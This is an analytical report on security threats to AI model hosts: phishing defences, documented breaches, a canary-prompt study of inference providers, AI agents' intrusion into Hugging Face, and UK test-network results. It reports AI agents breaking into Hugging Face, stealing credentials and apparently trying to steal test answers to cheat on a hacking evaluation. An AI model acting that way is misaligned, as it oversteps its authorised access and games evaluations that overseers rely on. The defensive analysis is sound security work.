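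*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results conflict. It analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, the study estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect, so better design may help. The study relied on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

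The randomised trials are the strongest evidence, and they suggest that ordinary training has little effect. A small benefit matters even less when an attacker needs only one success, as in Nevo's example of 50 employees who can read the weights. If each employee independently has a 10% chance of clicking on a given phishing email, the chance that nobody clicks is about 0.5%. Training that lowers each person's risk to 8.3% raises that chance to only 1.3%.

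HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the security chief of UC San Diego Health, where the 2023 trial took place, still relies on alert staff. The organisation receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half. Even if its defences worked 99.9% of the time, about 15,000 potentially malicious messages could get through each month.

### Warnings, staff reports and login keys

The 2021 trial also tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails, and these worked much better than training. Staff who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while a group of about the same size that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer. A longer warning that explained what looked wrong was not significantly better than the short one.

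These warnings may help less in practice. The company put them only on its own fake phishing emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also mark harmless emails, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings, as Axelsson expected security officers to do.

Staff can also help by reporting suspicious emails, even if some of their colleagues have already clicked. The company added a report button to its email program. About 10% of the reports of fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, probably including one within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

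Fast reports let a company delete the remaining copies of the message and block the fake website, although the trial did not measure how many breaches this prevented. The method also depends on many people receiving the message. At the same reporting rates, an attacker who writes only to the five engineers with access to a model's weights should expect about one report at most, and quite possibly none.

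Automated triage made all these reports manageable. A commercial system checked each reported email more thoroughly than the ordinary filter could. Of 7,191 reports about emails outside the exercise, it left only 689 for people to decide, or about 1.5 a day. More than 80% of the reported emails were harmless or spam, so without the system the IT department would have spent most of its time on false alarms. This is good evidence that the system saved work, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because people did not decide the other cases and could have missed some of its mistakes.

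Phishing-resistant login is meant to protect accounts even when someone clicks a phishing link. Many companies already require a second proof of identity besides a password, often a code sent to a phone. An attacker can ask for the code too, by phone or through a fake website, and Kutscher reports that voice phishing frequently gets around ordinary protections of this kind. A hardware login key is harder to get around because it holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the website where its owner registered it. A fake website therefore receives nothing that an attacker can use on the real one. Password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site give similar but weaker protection.

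Ho and colleagues think that tools such as login keys are probably a better investment than training. Their trial did not test these tools, so the recommendation is based on how the tools work rather than on a measured fall in breaches. The argument is still strong, because a login key doesn't depend on an employee noticing a suspicious address.

Attackers can get around login keys. They can persuade a help desk to register a new device, or steal the session cookie that keeps a user logged in after login. Mandiant has seen intruders use stolen cookies and long-lived access tokens to move from one company's systems into those of its customers. A company that hosts a model therefore also needs strict checks before anyone resets an account, and access tokens that expire quickly.

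## What intruders have taken from companies that host models

Intruders who break into companies that host models usually take customers' prompts, account details and credentials. Few thefts of model weights are well documented, and the clearest case was at a small company in 2022. The best evidence comes from researchers who set a trap for intruders, but the record is incomplete because it includes only breaches that somebody noticed and made public.

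### Cases from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, intruders stole a complete image model from NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. A few days after the model's launch, they got into the company's GitHub account and other repositories and took source code and weights, which soon spread through file-sharing networks. NovelAI announced the breach within days. The intruders apparently did not need to break into the servers that handled customers' requests, because the company kept another copy of the weights elsewhere. RAND later warned about such extra copies. Hobbyists were soon running the stolen model on their own computers and building new models from it.

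In OpenAI's best-known intrusion, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read a forum where employees discussed the design of its technology, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, who learned of the breach from the newspaper more than a year after it happened. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

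Hugging Face has had two breaches. In May 2024, somebody gained access to secrets from Spaces, its service for hosting users' applications. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* describes how Hugging Face revoked the affected tokens and advised all users to replace theirs. Such secrets often give access to accounts at other companies, so their theft can affect more than the first victim. In July 2026, AI agents broke in and also reached credentials, along with some internal datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

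### Two million planted secrets

From July to November 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and credentials that appeared nowhere else. Some of the credentials were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every use. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of the well-known security testing tool Metasploit, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

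Dragos found attackers stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the secrets planted as bait travelled alongside real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

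The largest breach involved a couple of hundred cloud keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request, to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker stole every request Dragos sent in those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. The attacker then made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, looking for more credentials in the empty accounts and trying to add users to keep access. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the attacker also tried to switch on the AI models Amazon offers through its cloud. A real company would have had to pay for whatever the attacker ran in its accounts.

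One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server held secrets from both. On 1 November this attacker began using an AI-driven hacking tool, but only to check that keys it already had still worked.

Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing a prompt after answering it. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic at the provider's entrance, before it reached the serving software. KBY Technologies rightly treats this as an interpretation rather than a confirmed cause. If it is correct, a promise not to store prompts could not have protected those requests.

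Dragos also found leaks that involved no break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. Customers could not always tell that their requests went to such sellers. One routing company forwarded some traffic to the marketplace without telling anyone, though it has since told Dragos that it stopped. Of the roughly 2,000 request routes Dragos traced, several hundred passed through a system it could not identify.

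Dragos planted links in prompts sent to the models of an unnamed Chinese AI developer. The developer's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts, including about two-thirds of those marked Zero Data Retention or "no data collection". They also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts of the same models, so those hosts were passing requests back to the developer. In one case, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on three desktop computers and three phones.

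### What a used secret can prove

A planted secret identifies a leak because it exists in only one prompt. Nobody could guess a long random key, so anyone who uses it must have got it from that prompt or a copy. Dragos can then look up when it sent the prompt, to which model, by which route and with what privacy setting. In an ordinary breach, investigators start from a suspicious event and work back through whatever logs survive, and they often cannot determine what the intruder read.

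A planted secret, like any canary token, reveals a theft only if the thief uses it, so at least three providers were breached. The breaches' start dates are also uncertain, because Dragos began sending prompts in July and could not have detected earlier thefts.

When someone uses a leaked secret, it shows which request the secret came from, but not always which machine leaked it. Requests often pass through a router and a reseller before they reach the provider, and each of these companies can read the whole prompt. Dragos narrowed down the source by comparing routes and by putting an image link in each request, which revealed the address of every system that opened the link.

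It also matters whether somebody opened a link or tried to log in with a key. Automatic systems open links for many reasons, some of them harmless. MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose models many hosts offer, gave such an explanation on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's findings. According to its notice, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them. The company said it had found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties, apart from these visits.

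Dragos has not said that MiniMax is the developer in its study, but the explanation affects how to read the workplace chat. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the planted link, and concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log containing only links would also have given them the full link. Either way, a company had kept part of a prompt for 24 days. The evidence for the three breaches is much stronger, because a security scanner would have no reason to log in to a stranger's cloud account and create new users.

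The study provides little evidence about whether intruders took weights, because Dragos put its secrets in prompts. An intruder who copies traffic where it enters a provider's systems could see those prompts but may never have had access to the file that contains the weights.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers. On 22 November it removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for one model. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method to run continuous checks, looking for hidden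 forwarding between companies, and asking providers for proof before it restores an endpoint's status.

OpenRouter had still not named the three companies by 1 December. They may or may not be the three that Dragos found, which Dragos has not named either. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, suggests three names based on a social-media post, but OpenRouter has not confirmed them. Customers must therefore rely mostly on a private notice or the provider's honesty to learn whether a provider has been breached.

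Together AI, a large American provider, did publish an account. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company collected samples of customers' prompts in June and July for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code. Automatic scanning detected the mistake and the company withdrew the code, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples. The intruder searched them for other credentials and tested those that looked useful, including five of Dragos's fakes.

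Together's scanner worked, but the theft happened before the mistake was corrected. Shorter-lived credentials and fewer stored prompts would have helped. The company has since moved towards both, and Zero Data Retention is now the default for new accounts. That setting seems useful against a thief who raids storage, though it does nothing to stop one who copies live traffic.

Novita, another provider, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. A customer might choose an outside host to keep prompts from a model's developer, and forwarding can defeat that purpose even if no criminal is involved.

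### Fireworks AI and NEAR AI

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. It discovered on 6 October that somebody had used internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that investigators attributed this first breach to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. The group took account and billing information. The breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a smaller set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

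The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later they went through the provider to reach those machines and run a program of their own. They gained access to internal data, invoices, payment histories and datasets. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. Because these were development machines, strong protection for the servers that handle customer requests would not have prevented this loss.

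Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was among the customers affected. It had used Fireworks to run openly released models inside its product and to classify how customers used AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links the exposure of Notion's chats to the second incident. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Fireworks did not warn that the intruders might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers until 6 November, 13 days after they reached the development machines. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer.

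NEAR AI, a provider that sells private access to open models, reported a smaller breach in November. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models, and gained control of software on one server and a way into other systems. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists the lost data: names, email addresses and other account details for about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. Logs had also exposed two customers' access keys. On 8 November the intruder could have watched live requests on the server, including some in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI detected the intrusion itself and published its account the next day, much faster than the companies in Dragos's study.

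### Stolen access and exposed servers

Thieves can also take over a paying customer's access to a model, an attack that security companies call LLMjacking. Google's security teams, including Mandiant, responded to several such cases in 2026 at banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms. Greig reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thief.

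At half a cent per thousand tokens, $100,000 buys 20 billion tokens, more than a person could read in a lifetime. Use on that scale suggests resale or heavy automation, which fits Google's findings. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who sell it. The sums show why criminals want credentials, but they come from serious cases that victims brought to professional investigators, so they are a poor guide to the average theft.

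Other owners leave a model open to anyone on the internet. IT Brew reported in January 2026 that unknown groups had asked decoy servers about 27,000 times how many states there are in the United States. An answer to this harmless question reveals that a model is running, and its wording can help identify which one. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, which ran the decoys, thinks a list of exposed models would be valuable to brokers who sell access. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute adds that intruders could query an exposed model about company documents it can reach, or use it to get into the rest of the server.

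Intruder, a security company, scanned one million exposed AI systems and concluded that the rush to deploy AI tools was undoing established security practice. A system can be visible on the internet and still require a password, so the figure is not a count of models that anyone could use, but it does show how many systems opportunistic attackers can search.

Some intruders only want to use the hardware. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes intruders who got in through an exposed part of Ray, a program for spreading work across many machines, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. They also altered the NVIDIA software that reports how busy a GPU is, so an owner who relied on that report could miss the theft. It would be safer to check the report against something the intruder does not control, such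 as the machines' electricity use.

### What the intruders were after

The table sorts the break-ins above by what the victims or researchers have reported stolen. It leaves out exposed servers and customers' stolen accounts.

| Break-in | Credentials | Customers' data | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NovelAI, 2022 | None reported | None reported | A complete model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None reported | None | None |
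| Hugging Face, 2024 | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Still under review in July | None reported |
| Three providers in the Dragos study, 2026 | Yes | Prompts | None reported |
| Together AI, 2026 | Decoys, and possibly real ones | Prompts | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 | Yes | Account details, datasets | "Incomplete models" |
| Fireworks AI, late October 2026 | None reported | Chats, billing details, datasets | None reported |
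| NEAR AI, 2026 | Two customers' keys | Account details, chats | None reported |

Credentials or customers' data appear in every row except the first two. The tampered LiteLLM package (covered in a later section) was also built to steal credentials. The claim that intruders mostly want credentials and data is therefore well supported. The evidence that they want computing time comes mainly from stolen accounts and exposed servers, although the unauthorised program on Fireworks' machines may be another case.

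This is weaker evidence about secret weights than it looks, because most of the companies in the table held few of them. Notion used Fireworks to run openly released models, and NEAR AI specialises in such models, whose weights anyone can download. The valuable weights at these companies belong to customers who have trained their own versions, and the first Fireworks breach affected some models of that kind. The phrase "incomplete models" could mean unfinished training runs or partial copies, and the difference matters a great deal to those customers.

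Stolen credentials may also give an intruder access to a company's model weights, since an administrator's key can open the store that holds them, as in the example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Most of the thieves here seem to have wanted money quickly and tried each key to see what it opened, but a patient intruder who wanted the weights could start the same way.

### How often thieves have taken weights

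NovelAI's loss is the clearest case of intruders taking a complete commercial model. The first Fireworks breach is a partial case. Two other well-known leaks involved no break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the leaked weights came from people who had permission to hold a copy, which supports Brundage's and Nevo's advice to give out fewer copies.

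All three losses of complete models became known because somebody posted the model publicly. A state that stole a model to use it would have good reason to keep the theft secret. We therefore learn mostly about leakers and vandals from the known cases, and very little about spies.

How reassuring the lack of a confirmed state theft is depends on how often such thefts become public. If each theft has the same independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that *n* thefts all stay secret is (1 − *d*)^*n*. When *d* is 50%, five thefts would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so the lack of a confirmed case would be good evidence of safety. It would be weak evidence if *d* were 10%, because all five would then stay secret 59% of the time.

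The cases in this section point towards the lower figure. Three providers failed to notice intruders copying customers' requests, in at least one case for months. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public, and OpenRouter notes that some providers affected in 2026 have published nothing. Dragos could catch prompt thieves because outsiders can plant secrets in prompts, but outsiders can't plant them next to a company's weights. However, a company with good controls on outgoing data should notice the theft of weights more easily than the theft of a prompt.

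There is also some indirect evidence that thefts of the best models have been uncommon. The Chinese companies accused of distillation put a great deal of effort into creating fraudulent accounts and asking Claude millions of questions. A company that already had Claude's weights would have had much less reason to do that. But a spy agency might not share what it steals, and a company that received one model might still want to imitate the next. This makes it less likely that stolen weights are circulating widely among Chinese developers, though a state could still have a copy.

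Frequent theft by criminals would probably have become known, because criminals sell or publish what they take. The record is therefore moderately reassuring about criminals, but it contains almost no evidence about capable states. A company that treats the absence of a known theft as proof of good security is relying on detection that has repeatedly failed at other hosts.

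## Whether AI-driven intruders change the balance

Ladish argues for defending weights on the assumption that good attacks are expensive, so even a state has to choose its targets. AI agents have made some attacks much cheaper. In July 2026 a group of agents broke into Hugging Face, and in December the UK government's testers reported that a model had taken over a well-secured test network at a typical cost of $168. But nobody was actively defending the test network, and Hugging Face's staff removed the intruders within days. It is therefore still unclear how much the balance has shifted against a company that monitors its systems.

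### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The intruders, OpenAI models being tested internally, used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the machines that do this work. According to Hugging Face, they then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for cloud accounts and server clusters, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

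Hugging Face followed its first notice with a post-mortem on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the post-mortem's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on an outside machine. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals. The busiest day was Saturday, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. About two-thirds of the actions fell on the weekend, when few people are likely to be at work.

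Early news reports, including one by Breached.company, described a single agent active for one weekend. Breached.company later corrected both points. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that there were at least 1,200 agents, that they began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, and that the company eventually had to rebuild about a third of its systems. These figures come from a little-known news site and deserve less weight than Hugging Face's own account. If the May date is right, the agents were probing Hugging Face for about two months before the July break-in.

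The known losses were small. The intruders got several of Hugging Face's service credentials, opened five customer datasets and read technical records of searches on the dataset server. The company found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or applications, and its published software packages were clean. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test of hacking ability by stealing the solutions, and the names of the five datasets fit that explanation. A thief who wanted customers' private models might have done far more damage with the same access.

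Most of what the public knew in July came from the victim, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts the company's 23 pages with OpenAI's much shorter contribution. According to Breached.company, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated on site without payment, and the published accounts agree on the forensics. Some uncertainty remains because logs are never complete. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that investigators can find no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed even if some data did leave.

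### AI in detection and forensics

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which is one way to deal with the base-rate problem described earlier. The system flagged the breach by connecting several signals, none of which revealed the intruders on its own.

The alarm may still have been slow to reach a person. Hugging Face says one of its repairs ensures that a serious alert pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before. The other repairs were also ordinary. Staff closed the paths that had let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what can run on the company's clusters.

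AI probably helped the defenders most after the break-in. Hugging Face staff had AI agents read the log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because a stolen credential remains useful until somebody identifies and replaces it.

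The estimate is the company's own, and no second team did the same work by hand for comparison. The investigators also had unusually good evidence, because while fighting the intrusion they recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. A careful human spy would probably leave much less evidence.

### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, using them over the internet as an ordinary customer. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, while the intruders faced no such limits.

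Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model deciphered most of the encrypted code that the agents had used. Because it ran in-house, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Dragos's findings make that precaution look more important than it did in July, since an investigator who sends live credentials to an inference provider may be leaking them again.

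The company advises choosing and testing such a model before an attack happens. It does not want providers to drop their safeguards. The advice seems right, but Hugging Face can follow it more easily than most victims because running models is its business. A smaller firm may have neither the hardware nor the staff. Providers could help by approving incident responders in advance, though a company that first applies during an attack may be approved too late.

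### Results on the UK's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A model starts with some access to the network and must reach a final target. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

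OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), also with no active defences in place. The table's May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and its December figures come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

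| Reported | Test network | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
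| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. The two Astra models found their own routes without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, had expected the range to last much longer.

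Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer of the public version could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the error does not explain why the models' results differed, though it may have made the network easier for all of them to attack.

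Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The difficulty labels are a rough guide, since the newer model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

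These results weaken Ladish's argument. If a model can find a previously unknown flaw for a few hundred dollars, a state has less reason to save the ones it has. The most difficult targets may still require expensive human work, as the Elite results suggest. But AISI considers its December findings consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets that threshold if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

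Safeguards on commercial models will keep this ability from many criminals for a while, but users can remove the safeguards on openly released models. In July, AISI found that these open models had lagged the best commercial ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had since moved closer. If the lag were still 6 to 10 months, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra at some point in 2027. AISI warns, however, that its finding is not a prediction of whether open models will match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

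### The case that attackers gain more

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that automated tools are good at tasks with a clear result, and that attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked, while defenders often cannot tell whether a measure prevented anything.

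Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have almost no consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the defender's own business. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, and that person works much more slowly than an agent that acts every 11 seconds.

This argument is strongest for changes to running systems. It applies much less to reading logs or sorting alerts, the tasks Hugging Face gave to AI, because a mistake there does not bring anything down. Chismon himself recommends starting with low-risk uses. AI can also look for weaknesses before an intruder does. AISI had several models spend two weeks searching a test copy of its research platform, which led its staff to find and fix several real problems.

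Attack figures have only recently begun to support the pessimistic view. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributes this mostly to hacking frameworks, originally made for security testing, that criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of these criminals may have switched tools, so attacks overall may not have risen as much as attacks that use AI.

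### The case that the networks were weak

The same agency also supplies much of the evidence for the opposite view, that AI mainly exposes poor engineering. None of the weaknesses in its November warning were new. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech in which the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point. He expects many more incidents because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, and he does not think AI has invented new ways to attack.

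Other cases from the summer fit this reading. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Elastic, which sells detection software, calls the path through Hugging Face familiar and says its rules already watch for each kind of behaviour involved. Elastic has an interest in saying so, and it is easier to match rules to an attack after reading the post-mortem. But Horatau, whose essay doesn't promote a detection product, reached a similar conclusion about the environment the agents came from.

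The Hugging Face intrusion is further evidence of weak networks. Cross reports that the agents ran on a research model comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a carefully built test network. If that is right, a model of similar ability got deep into a real company's network. Hugging Face's network may have been easier to break into, or a large number of agents with plenty of time may have made up for the model's weakness.

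Zero Energy is harder to explain on this reading. Its builders followed good practice, and the two newest models still got through every time. This suggests that good design alone will not keep such models out. Zero Energy did not test the other half of sound engineering, noticing an intruder and responding before the damage spreads. OpenAI failed in its response to an early alarm, and better network design would not have fixed that.

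The second reading seems closer to the truth for the breaches known so far, since most of them used weaknesses that a careful company could have removed. The December results make that reading a much less reliable guide to the next year. A company that has fixed its obvious flaws can no longer assume that an intruder will need months of skilled work to find the others.

### What tests against defended networks would show

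AISI's ranges, as it described them in July, had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, similarly said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the field was very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Hugging Face announced its breach nine days later, providing some real-world evidence on that question.

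A little arithmetic shows why defenders matter so much. Suppose that each attempt on a network succeeds with probability *s*, gets the intruder caught and locked out with probability *d*, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so that the intruder can try again. The chance of eventual success is then

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If no one is monitoring for intrusions, *d* is zero and the intruder always gets in eventually, even at Mythos Preview's success rate of 30%. If defenders catch 30% of attempts, the intruder's chance of getting in falls to a half, and if they catch 60%, it falls to a third. A low success rate on an undefended range is therefore less reassuring than it seems, though it may be more reassuring on a defended one.

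The Astra models rarely need a second attempt, so defenders would have to interrupt the first. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours, while Mandiant's median dwell time is 14 days, more than 20 times as long. Hugging Face detected its intruders faster than the median, but they still had a whole weekend.

The most useful experiment would run the same model against the same network repeatedly, with and without a competent security team, and record when the team noticed and how far the intruder had got by then. Runs with skilled human attackers would show whether AI intruders are harder to catch or only faster. Some defenders should also have AI tools, since Hugging Face's experience suggests these could make a large difference. If ordinary teams usually stopped the models before they reached anything valuable, that would strongly support the view that sound engineering is enough.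 If good teams with AI tools repeatedly failed to stop them, Chismon's view would hold beyond the next few months.

For a hosted model, the test should also record whether the intruder could get the weights out, which depends less on speed than the rest of the attack does. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, which requires defenders to keep up with faster attackers. A tight limit on outgoing data would still make copying the weights take months, however quickly an AI found them. But the limit would only work if the intruder couldn't change it, and models that can take over a whole network might also take over the account that controls the limit.

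## Malicious packages and model files on the way to the server

An attacker who can't break into a server may be able to get its owner to install hostile code. The code arrives through the normal update process and runs with the permissions of whatever program loads it. In 2026, criminals put credential-stealing code into genuine packages that AI developers use, and researchers found a small number of hostile files among the models that people share online. A company that had locked the exact contents of its software beforehand would have avoided the package attacks described here, but hostile model files are harder to screen out.

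### How much outside code a model server runs

A program that serves a model depends on packages written by other people, which depend on more packages. Companies usually ship them all in a container image, which also includes parts of an operating system. The GPU driver underneath comes from the chip maker and has more privileges than an ordinary program. Some model files contain code, and models and datasets can come with scripts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset.

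Python puts no barrier between packages that run in the same program, so a small library for formatting dates can read the same files, memory and credentials as the code that serves the model, including customers' prompts and possibly the weights. Few companies could review every package they use, and the public indexes that distribute packages can't review everything either. PyPI, the main public index for Python, receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

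### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface. It can run as a gateway that holds a paid key for each company, like the proxies among Wiz's decoys. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

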